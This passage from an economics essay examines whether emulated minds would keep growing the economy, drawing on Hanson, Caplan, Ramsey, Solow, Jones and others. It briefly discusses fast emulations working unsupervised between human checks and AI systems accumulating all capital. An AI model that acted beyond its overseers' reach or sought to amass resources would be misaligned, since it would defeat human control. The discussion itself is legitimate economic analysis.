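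During a population boom, however, the formula implies impatience. If the population doubles every month, ρ is about 69% a month, and a benefit that arrives in a year is worth 1/4,096 of the same benefit today, because a copy made now could have thousands of descendants by then. Selected minds would insist on very high returns during the boom and become patient only as it ended.

Rogers's model also predicts that people discount future benefits to themselves, because they have fewer children ahead of them as they age. A 20-year-old woman should value help surviving at 40 only about half as much as the same help now. An emulation that didn't age would not have this reason to discount the future, though Hanson suspects that minds become less able to learn after a few centuries.

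None of this would be true of emulations at first. They would start with human patience, so fast ones would be impatient in calendar time. If a mind running at a thousand times human speed discounted each year it experienced by 2.4%, it would need a 26-billion-fold return to wait one calendar year. Hanson similarly noted in 1994 that interest rates would seem smaller to fast minds, so they would be less tempted to invest. Greater patience would have to come from selection among clans, and how long that took would depend on how much faster the patient clans grew.

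### Caplan's objection that owners would choose

In Hanson's argument, emulations decide whether to be copied, but Caplan thinks humans would decide for them. Ordinary humans begin by owning everything in *The Age of Em*, and Caplan objected on Econlib that these owners would be enormously rich and in charge. Growth would then depend on what the owners wanted, and what emulations wanted would hardly matter.

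In a later post on Econlib, Caplan argued that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. The first owners would control which brains to copy and what situations the copies woke up in. They would pick docile people and treat them as slaves, since this would be cheaper than treating them well. Slave owners in the past often didn't know how much a slave could produce, which made threats wasteful, but an owner of emulations could run a few dozen copies under life-or-death pressure and find out. Caplan saw little reason for this control to ever weaken, since owners would keep choosing docile minds and would face little danger of rebellion.

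Hanson doubted that docile minds would be the most profitable. In *My Caplan Turing Test* (2016), he argued that owners would prioritize docility only if emulations rebelled often and at great cost, and that docility doesn't describe today's most productive workers very well. His review of research on slavery, *The Future of Slavery*, found no data on slaves and docility. Psychologists group docility with passivity, which tends to go with neuroticism and agreeableness. In most jobs, agreeable people are somewhat more productive and neurotic people are less productive.

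Hanson thinks threats work mainly for routine physical labour. Caplan's best counterexample is the Soviet nuclear programme, where scientists worked under threat of death and built a bomb quickly. The programme shows that frightened people can do difficult work, but not that they did it better than free scientists would have.

The first brain scans would destroy the brain, as Hanson pointed out in *Caplan Debate Status*. The first people scanned would therefore be volunteers who expected decent treatment for their copies, unless somebody killed them for their scans. That gives the first emulations some protection, though not from someone who later stole a file.

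Peter McCluskey, another commenter on Econlib, pointed out that human owners would have trouble supervising fast workers. If a worker runs a thousand times faster than a human and the owner checks on it once a day, the worker has nearly three years between checks. McCluskey compared this to supervising sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. Top managers might run much faster and could do millennia of work between checks. A firm that waited for human approval would probably lose to one that let its managers decide.

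Hanson conceded in *Caplan on Age of Em* that humans could own most of such an economy for a while and direct how it spent its spare resources. If the owners are content, like the people in Vollrath's heaven, they could tell their emulations to put on concerts and stop building machines. Woolsey asked why human owners would let anyone use resources just to increase the number of emulations. Owners who wanted only concerts would have no reason to allow it.

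But owners differ from each other too. Suppose 999 spend all their profits on concerts while one spends hers on more machines and more docile workers. If her holdings double every month, she will own as much as all the others combined after ten months, even if her emulations want nothing at all. So if Caplan is right, selection acts on the owners' wants rather than the emulations'. It may also take longer, since the owners he describes are slow and may make laws to restrain each other. But selection still happens unless the owners can prevent all reinvestment.

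### Being outnumbered

Suppose the historian has her ten units of compute, her backups and her afternoons in Rome. She accepts all of Hanson's argument and believes that in two years minds like her will be one in a million. This belief gives her a reason to make copies only if she cares about her share of the population, or if a large population of strangers would threaten her hardware.

The minds that outnumber her may not want growth either. The lawyer was copied because she accepted an offer, and her ten-millionth copy could be as neutral as she was about having more lawyers around. Hansson and Stuart claim only that selected agents act *as if* they were maximising something. A clan could get the highest return on its wealth because its members love legal work and find shopping dull, even if none of them ever thinks about the size of the economy.

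In 1994, Hanson advised readers who did not want many copies of themselves to get used to the idea of leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage", but he gave them no reason to want more.

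## What growth models say about agents with no drive to accumulate

In standard models of economic growth, the economy can grow without anyone wanting it to. Capital grows in these models when people save, which means using part of the year's output to build machines instead of consuming it. People may save because they love wealth, because they are patient, out of habit, or because they never got round to spending the money. If emulations had no love of wealth, growth would stop in some of these models and continue unchanged in others.

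### Saving out of habit

In Robert Solow's model of 1956, people save a fixed share of their income, s, and a fixed share of their capital, δ (delta), wears out each year. With capital K and output Y,

yearly change in K = s × Y − δ × K

Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) compares capital in the Solow model to water in a leaky bucket. Saving adds capital, and wear removes more of it the more there is, so the amount settles where the two are equal. Solow didn't explain why people save, so all we can do in his model is change the saving rate, s.

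In the family estate example, output equals the square root of capital, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. With 100 units of capital, the estate produces 10. If the family saves half of that, it replaces exactly what wears out, and the estate stays the same size. If the family saves nothing, it can consume all 10 in the first year, but after 14 years it has lost half its capital and produces only about 7. Emulations content with what they had would therefore have to keep building replacement hardware to maintain it.

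A thriftier family's estate would also stop growing eventually. If the family saved three quarters of its output, the estate would level off at 225 units of capital and produce 15 units a year, because each extra unit of capital adds less output than the last but wears out just as fast. A drive to accumulate can make Solow's economy larger, but lasting growth in output per head has to come from better technology.

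### Saving because it pays

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) asked how much people should save if they care only about present and future consumption. Suppose a mind can invest at a return r and discounts future satisfaction at a rate ρ, its time preference. It can consume one more unit today, or invest it and consume more next year. It should keep shifting consumption into the future until the two choices are equally good, which happens when the value of an extra unit falls at a rate of r − ρ a year.

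In the model of working hours, θ set how quickly extra consumption loses value. If consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more unit falls by about θ%. So

growth of consumption = (r − ρ)/θ

With a return of 30%, time preference of 2% and θ = 2, a mind's consumption grows by 14% a year. The mind has no wish to accumulate, and saves because the high return lets it consume much more later. If it discounted the future at 30%, the same rate as the return, its consumption would not grow. At 40%, its consumption would shrink by 5% a year.

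Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used the same formula in reverse to find the return that investors demand: r = ρ + θg, where g is the growth of consumption per head. He took ρ to be about 3% and θ about 1, so people whose consumption grows by 2% a year demand 5%. In his account, the return investors demand depends on human nature, while technology determines how many projects can pay it.

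Fast emulations are impatient in calendar time, so even a 30% annual return may not be enough to make them accumulate wealth. A mind that runs at 15 times human speed and discounts each year it experiences by 2% discounts each calendar year by about 30%, so at that return it would have no reason to let its consumption grow. In Ramsey's account, someone who discounts the future faster than capital earns borrows, and their consumption falls until, after paying interest, they have barely enough to live on.

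### Bliss

Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyments less than earlier ones, so for most of his paper he set ρ to zero. People who don't discount the future would be willing to save for a very long time, and the goal he gave them was Bliss, the highest rate of enjoyment they could ever obtain. They might reach it because more capital could no longer give them more income or leisure, or because they already enjoyed themselves as much as anyone could conceive of, so more income or leisure wouldn't help.

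An emulation with ample compute and no prospect of new wants has reached Bliss by the second route. It saves only enough to replace worn-out hardware. Even a return of 30% a year would not lead it to save more, because it has no use for the extra income. Ramsey noted that people at Bliss can stay there even if capital earns more than their rate of time preference.

Before they reach Bliss, however, Ramsey's people save a great deal. His rule is that

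saving × value of one more pound of consumption = Bliss − present enjoyment

He illustrated it with made-up figures for a family.

| Yearly spending | Enjoyment |
|---|---|
| £150 | 2 |
| £200 | 3 |
| £300 | 4 |
| £500 | 5 |
| £1,000 | 6 |
| £2,000 | 7 |
| £5,000 | 8 (Bliss) |

A family with an income of £500 should spend £200 and save £300. At £200 it is 5 units short of Bliss, and spending one more pound would add about 1/60 of a unit. Keynes gave Ramsey a simple explanation for this. If the family saves £299 instead of £300, it reaches every later stage 1/300 of a year late. It therefore loses 1/300 of the 5 units by which Bliss beats its present life, which is also 1/60 of a unit, so the loss cancels the gain from spending the extra pound.

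Ramsey admitted that nobody would normally suggest saving three fifths of such an income. His example still shows that the prospect of reaching a limit to their wants can make minds accumulate quickly, even though they will stop when they reach it.

Ramsey also assumed that new inventions wouldn't change the limit. He thought people would have reason to save more now if inventions gave them new needs, and could save less if inventions made income easier to earn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* explains that he also took future numbers of people as given. Emulations could choose their numbers, and every copy would need £5,000 of its own to reach Bliss.

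### When workers are a kind of capital

Returns to capital fall in Solow's model because it accumulates faster than the workers who use it. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, point out that a person with two hands gets less use from a third hammer than from the first two. If a factory can make hands too, it can keep adding hammers without this problem.

We can therefore count the hardware that runs emulated workers as capital, along with the machines they operate. If twice as much of everything produces twice as much output, then

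Y = A × K

where A is a constant. This is the AK model. Putting it into Solow's equation gives a growth rate of s × A − δ, which stays the same however large the economy becomes.

Suppose each unit of capital produces 0.4 units a year and 10% of the capital wears out each year, so the return after wear is 30%. The table compares this economy with the family estate.

| Share of output saved | Estate: yearly output in the long run | Copyable workers: growth per year |
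|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −10% |
| 25% | 5 | 0% |
| 50% | 10 | 10% |
| 75% | 15 | 20% |
| 100% | 20 | 30% |

If everyone loses interest in getting richer, the estate ends up smaller, whereas the copying economy stops growing. What minds want therefore matters much more once workers can be copied, unless some minds save for another reason.

Patience could be that reason. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) derives the growth rate for Ramsey's savers in an AK economy as (A − ρ − δ)/θ. With the numbers above, ρ = 2% and θ = 2, people save 60% of output and the economy grows 14% a year. If extra consumption loses value faster, with θ = 10, they save 32% and growth falls to 2.8% a year but continues indefinitely.

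Nobody knows whether saving would rise in an economy where AI replaces workers. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu find that even a simple model without new technology gives growth above 30% a year, if running an AI that replaces a worker is cheap enough. They think saving might rise, because capital would earn more and wealth might pass to people who save a lot. But it might also fall, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now.

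The AK model is accurate only if returns don't fall at all. The Foundation for American Innovation calls this a "knife-edge" condition, because growth eventually stops if doubling the inputs even slightly less than doubles output. Emulations would still need land and energy, which factories can't copy, so the condition will fail sooner or later. How soon depends on how important those resources are. Trammell and Patel estimate that around 5% of world income goes to natural resources. If that share stayed fixed, and capital started with the 30% return above, patient savers with ρ = 2% would keep adding capital until it had grown nearly 30 billion-fold. With a share of one third, they would stop after it had grown 37-fold. Trammell and Patel expect the share to rise a great deal if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world, though perhaps not for a long time.

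Economic Forces raises a different difficulty, which is that investors also lose money when a new model makes last year's hardware obsolete. If capital loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3% on top, the return before these losses must be at least 33%, however much capital there already is. This would slow investment while hardware was improving quickly. But an obsolete machine still runs as many minds as it did when it was new, and machines would stop becoming obsolete if improvement stopped. So the argument is stronger against rapid growth during a burst of innovation than against growth by copying the same machine.

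Economies don't yet behave like an AK world. Trammell and Patel explain that better technology in such a world would raise the growth rate itself, because capital would reproduce faster. But the growth rate in the richest countries has been roughly steady for centuries.

### Wealth that grows by default

So far, minds at Bliss have stopped saving because they have nothing to save for. But saving is what happens to income that nobody spends. Suppose an owner has 100 units of wealth, earns 10% a year and spends 5 units a year on everything she wants. Her wealth after t years is

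W = 50 + 50 × e^(0.1t)

Her wealth doubles in about 11 years and reaches almost 7,500 in 50 years, although she still spends 5 a year and never wanted to be richer.

The amount she starts with matters, because 50 units would earn exactly what she spends.

| Wealth at the start | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 23 | none left after 16 years |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 55 | 64 | 792 |
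| 100 | 186 | 7,471 |

With 50 units her wealth stays constant, but a single bad year would put her on the path to ruin. If she wants to be safe, she will hold somewhat more than 50, and her wealth will then grow unless she acts to stop it. So a secure and contented mind could accumulate without limit because it was cautious at the start.

To prevent this, she could give the surplus away, but the recipients might reinvest it. She could also leave it idle, for example by keeping spare hardware switched off until it wears out, or avoid earning it by owning fewer machines, as Vollrath suggested people might. Each option requires a decision that she may not care enough to make.

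Institutions can also keep accumulating wealth after their founders have lost interest in doing so. American charitable foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel think this rule would do very little to limit foundations' growth if interest rates were many times higher. A foundation that earned 30% a year and spent 5% would double its wealth about every three years. They also expect people to invest more in ways to stop their heirs from spending an inheritance quickly, such as trusts. An emulation that doesn't age might never leave her fortune to heirs who could squander it.

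### Who would use the output

Someone has to pay the owner her 10%. If she lends her surplus to a neighbour who wants a larger virtual Rome, he pays the interest out of his future income. But if every mind is content, nobody wants to borrow for consumption, and new factories have no customers. The Foundation for American Innovation makes a similar objection to forecasts of explosive growth. If owners spent all their income on building more capital, it argues, production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse, and the owners would be left with something like China's ghost cities.

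An economy without final consumers is possible, at least on paper. In 1937, the mathematician John von Neumann published a model in which goods are used only to make other goods and people's wants play no part. Workers receive just what they need to keep working, which counts as an input, like fuel. Owners reinvest everything else. Von Neumann proved that such an economy has a maximum rate at which all its goods can expand together, and that the interest rate equals this rate.

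For example, suppose a machine lasts one year and houses the emulation that operates it. In that year, it can use one unit of energy to make either three new machines or six units of energy. The economy starts with 300 machines and 300 units of energy. If 200 machines make machines and 100 make energy, it ends the year with 600 of each. It can double this way every year without producing anything for the emulations to enjoy. Spending output on what they want can only slow this growth. If they used half of each year's output for virtual Romes, they would have 300 of each left and the economy would not grow.

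Von Neumann didn't ask why anyone would run an economy like this. A contented owner has no reason to pay for a machine whose only product is more machines. If all owners are content, the return measured in machines might still be 100% a year, but it would be worth nothing to them. So accumulation by default is most plausible when contented minds live among others who still want things. If everyone is content, accumulation requires a trust or an automated fund that keeps reinvesting because nobody stops it.

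But the objection about missing consumers is weaker for emulations than for ordinary machines, because the energy counted as fuel in the example also keeps a mind alive, and each new worker consumes output. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar case, in which growth speeds up but people no longer enjoy the gains because AI captures more and more of the economy. With emulations, the minds running on the machines would have a use for the extra output even if the machines' original owners did not.

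### Wanting wealth for itself

Some economists give the people in their models a direct desire for wealth. Heng-fu Zou did so in his 1994 paper *'The spirit of capitalism' and long-run growth*, tracing the idea through Adam Smith, Marx, Weber and Keynes. He argued that countries with more of this spirit can have permanently different growth rates. In *The Spirit of Capitalism, Savings, Asset Pricing and Growth* (2011), he described this spirit as "accumulation for the sake of accumulation".

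To see what the desire does, suppose a mind's satisfaction at each moment is

ln(c) + γ × ln(K)

where c is its consumption, K is its wealth and γ (gamma) is the weight it gives to being wealthy. If its wealth earns a constant return r, the mind does best to spend a fraction ρ/(1 + γ) of its wealth each year, and its wealth grows at

r − ρ/(1 + γ)

Let both r and ρ be 30%, so that without a love of wealth the mind would stand still.

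| Weight on wealth, γ | Share of wealth spent each year | Growth of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 4 | 6% | 24% |

On the family estate, where returns fall, the same desire only makes the family stop accumulating later. With a time preference of 2.4%, a family with γ = 1 stops at about 146 units of capital instead of 46, and consumes 4.8 a year instead of 4.5. It could consume 5 a year with only 100 units, but it would rather have the extra capital.

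Rehme (2016) points out that people in Zou's model value the absolute amount they own, whereas people in a model by Bakshi and Chen value their wealth relative to other people's. A desire for absolute wealth would make even a solitary mind accumulate, but a desire for relative wealth works like the wish for status and depends on how much others own.

It is hard to tell how strongly humans desire wealth for its own sake. *Romer Meets Weber-Schumpeter* (Wang and Zou, 2025) fits a model to American data and credits this desire, the "spirit of capitalism", with more than half of the country's long-run growth. That estimate depends on the model being right, and people may also save because they plan far ahead or want to leave money to their children. *Consumption, Wealth, Frugality, and Long-Run Growth* (Yang and Zhang, 2021) models the desire a little differently, by assuming that being wealthy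 makes people care less about consuming one more unit. If so, some frugality comes from wealth itself and doesn't require any special greed.

A miser with fixed spending would behave exactly like the contented owner whose wealth grows by default, except when somebody asked for the surplus.

### Who ends up owning the capital

Minds won't all be equally patient, and small differences in patience have large effects in these models. Ramsey imagined families who live for ever and discount the future at different rates. Once the economy settles down, it is divided between "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". The thrifty are the families whose discount rate is below the interest rate, and the improvident are those whose rate is above it.

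In 1980, Robert Becker (not the Becker of Becker and Barro) proved a similar result for households with unlimited wants, as long as they can't borrow against future wages. The most patient household ends up owning all the capital, and everyone else lives on wages. Suppose one household discounts the future at 2% and another at 3%. As long as capital earns more than 2%, the patient household keeps saving, which adds capital and lowers the return. When the return reaches 2%, the patient household is content to hold what it has, but the other still prefers to consume more now and have less later, so it gradually sells its capital until it has none.

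In an AK economy the return on capital never falls, so the less patient household needn't become poor. At a 30% return with θ = 2, its consumption grows by 13.5% a year and the patient household's by 14%. The less patient household's share of the economy still shrinks towards zero, but slowly, because the ratio between the two households' consumption doubles only about every 140 years.

Emulations could differ far more than this just by running at different speeds. If minds discount by 2% for each year of experience, one running at ten times human speed discounts a calendar year by 20%, and one at a hundredth of human speed discounts it by 0.02%. With θ = 2, the slow mind's consumption would double relative to the fast one's about every seven years. By Becker's reasoning, capital would tend to pass to the slowest minds, which are likely to include retired ones that want very little.

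Trammell and Patel apply this kind of reasoning to a world in which AI can do all work. They expect nearly all wealth to end up with people who start out rich, save the most, and take enough investment risk to keep growing their wealth without going bankrupt. Their reasons for saving don't matter. High birth rates wouldn't help a group gain a larger share, because almost all income would come from capital.

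If the reason for saving doesn't matter, a contented owner can accumulate more wealth than one whose wants keep growing. At a 10% return, the owner who starts with 100 units and always spends 5 a year has about 7,500 units after fifty years, provided she doesn't give any away. An owner who starts with the same amount but spends 5% of her wealth each year, because she keeps finding new things to enjoy, has about 1,200.

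Economic Forces accepts that owners of capital could receive a much larger share of income, but doubts that it would approach 100%. A share near 100% would require machines to replace labour perfectly, or capital to outgrow labour forever. Emulations could meet the first condition more easily than most AI systems, since an emulation can by definition do the mental work of the person it copies.

The blogger thezvi, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but thinks some of the premises are absurd, including that humans remain the main owners of capital and that everyone goes on respecting property rights, even over galaxies. He expects that if AI systems could own capital, those instructed to seek the highest returns would end up with all of it. In an economy of emulations, the slowest owners would be most at risk of losing their property.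 A mind running at a hundredth of human speed experiences about three and a half days in a calendar year, so faster minds could repeal the laws that protect its wealth before it had time to respond.

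## What happens to innovation if the number of minds stops growing

Hardware can accumulate without new inventions, but on the family estate, output per mind can keep rising only if someone invents better technology. If emulations want no more copies of themselves and their number stops growing, the usual models of innovation predict that new ideas will keep coming, but more and more slowly.

### Why ideas depend on numbers

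Any number of people can use an idea at once, as the economist Paul Romer emphasised in 1990, while most goods can serve only so many. Jones (2022) gives the example of a spreadsheet program in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. If a million workers each need a computer, factories have to make a million computers, but a programmer has to write the software only once.

Each mind's income therefore depends on the total number of ideas, no matter how many minds share them. The faster drafting method added 10,000 books a year when a thousand emulated translators used it, and would have added 10 million if a million had. A million translators would also make more discoveries than a thousand, and each translator could use all of those discoveries.

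Jones turns this into a model of growth. If L is the number of researchers and A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive it makes people, then

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers make fewer than twice as many discoveries, because some of them find the same things. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. With λ = 1 and β = 3, once productivity has doubled, the next 1% improvement takes eight times as much research as it did before.

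For growth to continue at a steady rate, the number of researchers has to rise just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. If it rises at a rate n, this happens when

growth rate of A = λ × n/β

If λ = 1 and β = 3, ideas keep growing by 1% a year as long as the number of researchers grows by 3% a year. Economists call this growth model semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

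Jones also thinks that better researchers probably couldn't substitute for more researchers in the long run. Education makes researchers more productive, but lifespan limits how long they can spend in school, so the gain comes only once. Population can grow exponentially because people reproduce in proportion to their numbers. Emulations that copy themselves would do the same, and a society of them that stopped copying would give up this source of exponential growth.

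### A fixed number of researchers

Suppose the number of researchers stays the same from now on. If ideas are growing at a rate g₀ today, their growth rate after t years is

g = g₀/(1 + β × g₀ × t)

With β = 3 and growth of 2% today, the growth rate halves when 3 × 0.02 × t = 1, which takes about 17 years. It takes another 33 years to halve again.

| Years from now | Growth with β = 3 | Productivity with β = 3 | Growth with β = 0.2 | Productivity with β = 0.2 |
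|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 1.6 | 1.7% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.29% | 1.9 | 1.4% | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 3.9 | 0.4% | 3,125 |

On this path, productivity eventually passes any given level, but with β = 3 each doubling takes eight times as long as the one before. The first takes 117 years, the second 933 and the third about 7,500. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009) argue in *When economic growth is less than exponential* that economists are too quick to treat anything slower than exponential growth as stagnation.

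How slow this feels depends on how fast a mind runs. After a thousand years with β = 3, growth is 0.033% per calendar year. A retired emulation running at a hundredth of human speed would see technology improve by about 3.3% in each year it experienced, which is faster than people see today. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would barely notice even 2% growth per calendar year.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

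With β = 0.2, the growth rate takes 250 years to halve instead of 17, so the forecast depends heavily on β. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tried to measure β in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). As Jones reports, American productivity growth has been stable or falling since the 1930s, while the number of researchers has multiplied. If ideas weren't getting harder to find, productivity growth should have risen with the number of researchers. The figures for the whole economy fit a β of about 3, assuming λ is 1.

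β varies widely between individual technologies. Chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years from 1971 to 2010, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research as in the early 1970s. The number of transistors had by then risen more than half a million-fold, so β was only about 0.2. For corn and soybeans, β is around 6 or 7.

Studies of migration suggest that β is lower than 3 for the whole economy. They estimate how much income per person rises when the population rises by 1%. In the model with λ = 1, this is 1/β per cent. Jones cites an estimate of 0.7% to 1.3% from European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920, and one of 0.89% from the settlement of East Germans in West Germany after the Second World War. These imply a β of about 1. At that value, productivity would rise by the same absolute amount every year, and its growth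 rate would take 50 years to halve.

Jones suggests that these estimates may be too high for the world as a whole, because a region that gains people may attract business from other regions. He adds that economists have done remarkably little work on measuring this number. Groth and colleagues found that post-war income per person in several rich countries fits a path of slowing growth very well, but they don't claim that it fits better than a return to steady exponential growth. Populations were also changing during those years, so the fit doesn't show what happens when population is constant.

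### Running faster instead of copying

Emulations that don't want copies of themselves could still run faster. If all the researchers ran ten times faster, they would do ten years' work in each calendar year, and growth would jump from 2% to 20% a year. But they would also use up the easier discoveries ten times faster. With β = 3, growth would fall back to 2% after 15 years.

| Years after the speed-up | Growth at human speed | Growth at ten times human speed | Productivity at human speed | Productivity at ten times human speed |
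|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 1.1% | 2% | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.29% | 0.33% | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.033% | 0.033% | 3.9 | 8.4 |

In the long run, the growth rate approaches 1/(β × t) however fast the minds think. The faster society stays about twice as productive as the slower one, but it no longer grows noticeably faster. Even the first burst of growth would be smaller if research depended on things that don't speed up with thought, such as how quickly plants grow in botany experiments.

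Moving more minds into research has a similar effect. Jones estimates that only one or two people in a thousand do research. If a society of emulations raised that share a hundredfold, each remaining worker would eventually be about 4.6 times as productive, but it could do this only once.

Such one-off gains can still last for decades. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950, and Jones attributes only about 0.3 percentage points of this to population growth. Most of the rest came from longer education, a growing share of people in research and better use of people's talents. An economy with such gains left to make can therefore keep growing long after its population stops.

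To keep growth at 2% with a fixed number of minds, the researchers would have to run 6% faster every year. Their compute would have to double about every 12 years, reaching about 10^26 times the starting amount after a thousand years. Steady innovation therefore requires ever more compute for research, whether that compute runs extra minds or speeds up existing ones.

Better chips would still provide some growth in research effort. Suppose emulated chip designers run twice as fast whenever they double the number of transistors on a chip, and factories can keep up with them. The first doubling takes two years. With β = 0.2, the second takes about 15% more work, but the designers now run twice as fast, so they finish in 14 months. The third takes eight months. If this pattern continued, they would complete infinitely many doublings in less than five years, but they would first reach the smallest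 transistor that physics allows. From then on, progress elsewhere would slow down in the usual way.

Jones describes a more general loop, in which machines do some of the research and a richer economy builds more machines. If machines do all the work, including research, growth in his model accelerates until the economy reaches the best possible technology, if there is one. After that, the economy can grow only by adding machines. An emulation's hardware is a machine in this sense, so a society with a fixed number of minds could still innovate rapidly, as long as somebody kept building hardware for them.

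### Who would do the research

These calculations assume that some minds keep doing research however little it yields. Groth and colleagues worked out the best plan for a population of constant size when new ideas get harder to find. If the population discounts the future at all, everyone eventually leaves research and growth stops. Growth can go on forever if the population gives the future full weight, as Ramsey thought it should.

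Research stops in the first case because its return shrinks. Suppose a year of research today raises output in every later year by 16% of what the research cost. If β = 3, a year of research yields an eighth as much, or 2%, once productivity has doubled. Someone who discounts the future at 3% a year would then rather spend the year on something else.

Firms would give up sooner, because they keep only part of the benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, while most of the rest went to consumers. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which the seller of a new technology invests too little in it because they can't collect its full value.

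Suppose a new drafting method costs 100 to develop and is worth 1 a year to each of a thousand translators. A firm that develops it and keeps 2% of the value earns 20 a year, a return of 20%. If the next method is worth just as much but costs 800, the return falls to 2.5%. A firm that needs 5% won't develop it, even though the translators together would recover the cost in less than ten months.

With ten times as many translators, the return on the second method would be 25%. So a population that keeps copying itself keeps enlarging the market for inventions, which helps to cover their rising cost. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) mentions Romer's related result that the incentive to do research disappears in a small enough population.

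Some discoveries need no such incentive. In that paper, Jones assumes that people come across new ideas during ordinary work, so a constant population never stops finding them. Emulations that do research out of curiosity wouldn't need a return either, but they might not choose the problems that matter most for output. They could learn a great deal about Roman history, for example, without making compute any cheaper.

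Owners might also fund research for other reasons. Someone who wants to live for another million years could pay for work on safer backups, and wouldn't mind that everyone else benefited for free. A government could pay researchers by taxing the people who gain from inventions. And someone who owned most of the economy would have a strong incentive to fund research even if she cared only about her own income, since she would receive most of the benefit.

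### If the number of minds falls

Emulations that never made copies might not even keep their numbers constant, since some would choose to stop running and others would lose all their backups. Jones shows that a shrinking population does much worse than a constant one. It loses researchers while ideas get harder to find, and productivity approaches a ceiling:

ceiling = today's productivity × (1 + β × g₀/(λ × η))^(1/β)

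Here η (eta) is the rate at which the population shrinks. If ideas are growing by 1% a year and the population starts to shrink by 1% a year, the ceiling is only about 60% to 90% above today's level, depending on the values of λ and β. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

He was writing about humans, who in rich countries already have too few children to replace themselves. Emulations with good backups would disappear much more slowly. If one in 10,000 vanished each year and none were replaced, productivity would have a ceiling of about 6.7 times today's level, assuming λ = 1 and β = 3. Replacing the lost minds would remove the ceiling, even if emulations were far less eager to copy themselves than those in Hanson's economy.

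### Low birth rates and growth so far

Countries with fewer births have not stagnated yet. Acemoglu and colleagues studied economic growth in 107 countries from 1970 to 2020, comparing those that started with similar incomes and workforces. Where the birth rate in 1950 was one percentage point lower (three births per hundred people instead of four, for example), GDP per working-age adult ended up about 26% higher. Total GDP was about the same, so fewer workers were producing about as much.

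Firms short of young workers may adopt labour-saving technology. In countries with lower birth rates, productivity rose faster, high-tech goods made up more of the exports, and a larger share of patents covered computing and communications.

Most of the cross-country result disappears when Acemoglu and colleagues account for education, urbanisation and world region together, and what remains could be due to chance. A similar pattern in wages across local labour markets in the United States remains after such checks, although the effect is smaller. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

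Acemoglu and colleagues consider their findings inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive growth, which would include Jones's. But both could be right about different places and periods. Jones warns against applying his model to single countries, because ideas cross borders. Luxembourg grows partly through foreign inventions, and a country with few children can install robots invented abroad. If births fall everywhere, though, the world will have fewer people to invent those robots.

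The gain from scarce labour could also come first and the loss of ideas later. Suppose birth rates fall worldwide, and the number of researchers therefore grows one percentage point a year more slowly. With β = 3, annual growth eventually falls by about a third of a percentage point. If the shortage of workers brings a single gain of 26%, the slower flow of ideas would take about 70 years or more to cancel it. The cross-country comparison covers only 50 years of growth, so it could show the gain and miss the eventual loss. Acemoglu and colleagues say that their results describe the past and may be a poor guide to the much faster ageing ahead.

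They also used deaths in the Second World War to separate the effect of having fewer young people from that of having fewer people overall. Most of the soldiers who died were young men, while civilians died at all ages. Across 31 countries, a loss of 1% of the population through military deaths was associated with about 9% higher income per person in 1985, and the same loss through civilian deaths with about 4% lower income. The estimates are imprecise, and the one for civilian deaths could easily be due to chance. But they suggest that a shortage of young workers raises income per person, while a smaller population by itself doesn't.

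That makes the study less reassuring for emulations, which don't age. If they stopped copying themselves, there would be fewer minds than there might have been, but the population wouldn't be especially short of young ones. Their labour would still stay expensive, so firms would have a reason to develop software that could do the work without being a mind. If such software could also do research, innovation could speed up again even if the emulations made no copies.

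## Whether selection for growth would work, and whether it could be stopped

The number of minds stays constant only if nobody multiplies, and Hanson argues that somebody will. Selection would fill an economy with minds that want growth only if minds differ in how much they want it, their copies inherit that desire, acting on it increases their numbers or wealth, and nothing stops them from expanding. Humans meet some of these conditions poorly, but emulations would meet most of them better. Stopping selection would therefore probably require restricting expansion.

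### Differences between minds

Some of the variation in how many children people want is genetic. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) cites an American study in which genes accounted for 24% to 76% of the variation in people's desires, ideals and expectations about family size.

Nobody has comparable figures for copies, and asking people might not help. In *Future Fertility*, Hanson describes a woman who expected not to want children but very much wanted them about a decade later. He concludes that people can't tell by introspection how much their descendants will want to reproduce. Someone who would refuse to be copied today might feel differently after two centuries as an emulation.

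If every emulation came from one person, they would all start out the same. Hanson expects a few hundred founders, which is probably enough for some to want copies of themselves much more than others do.

### Whether large families produce large families

Demographers disagree about whether selection will reverse the worldwide fall in birth rates. The United Nations assumes in its forecasts that once a country's birth rate has fallen, it fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with an equation that animal breeders use:

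change in fertility per generation = h² × (θ − f)

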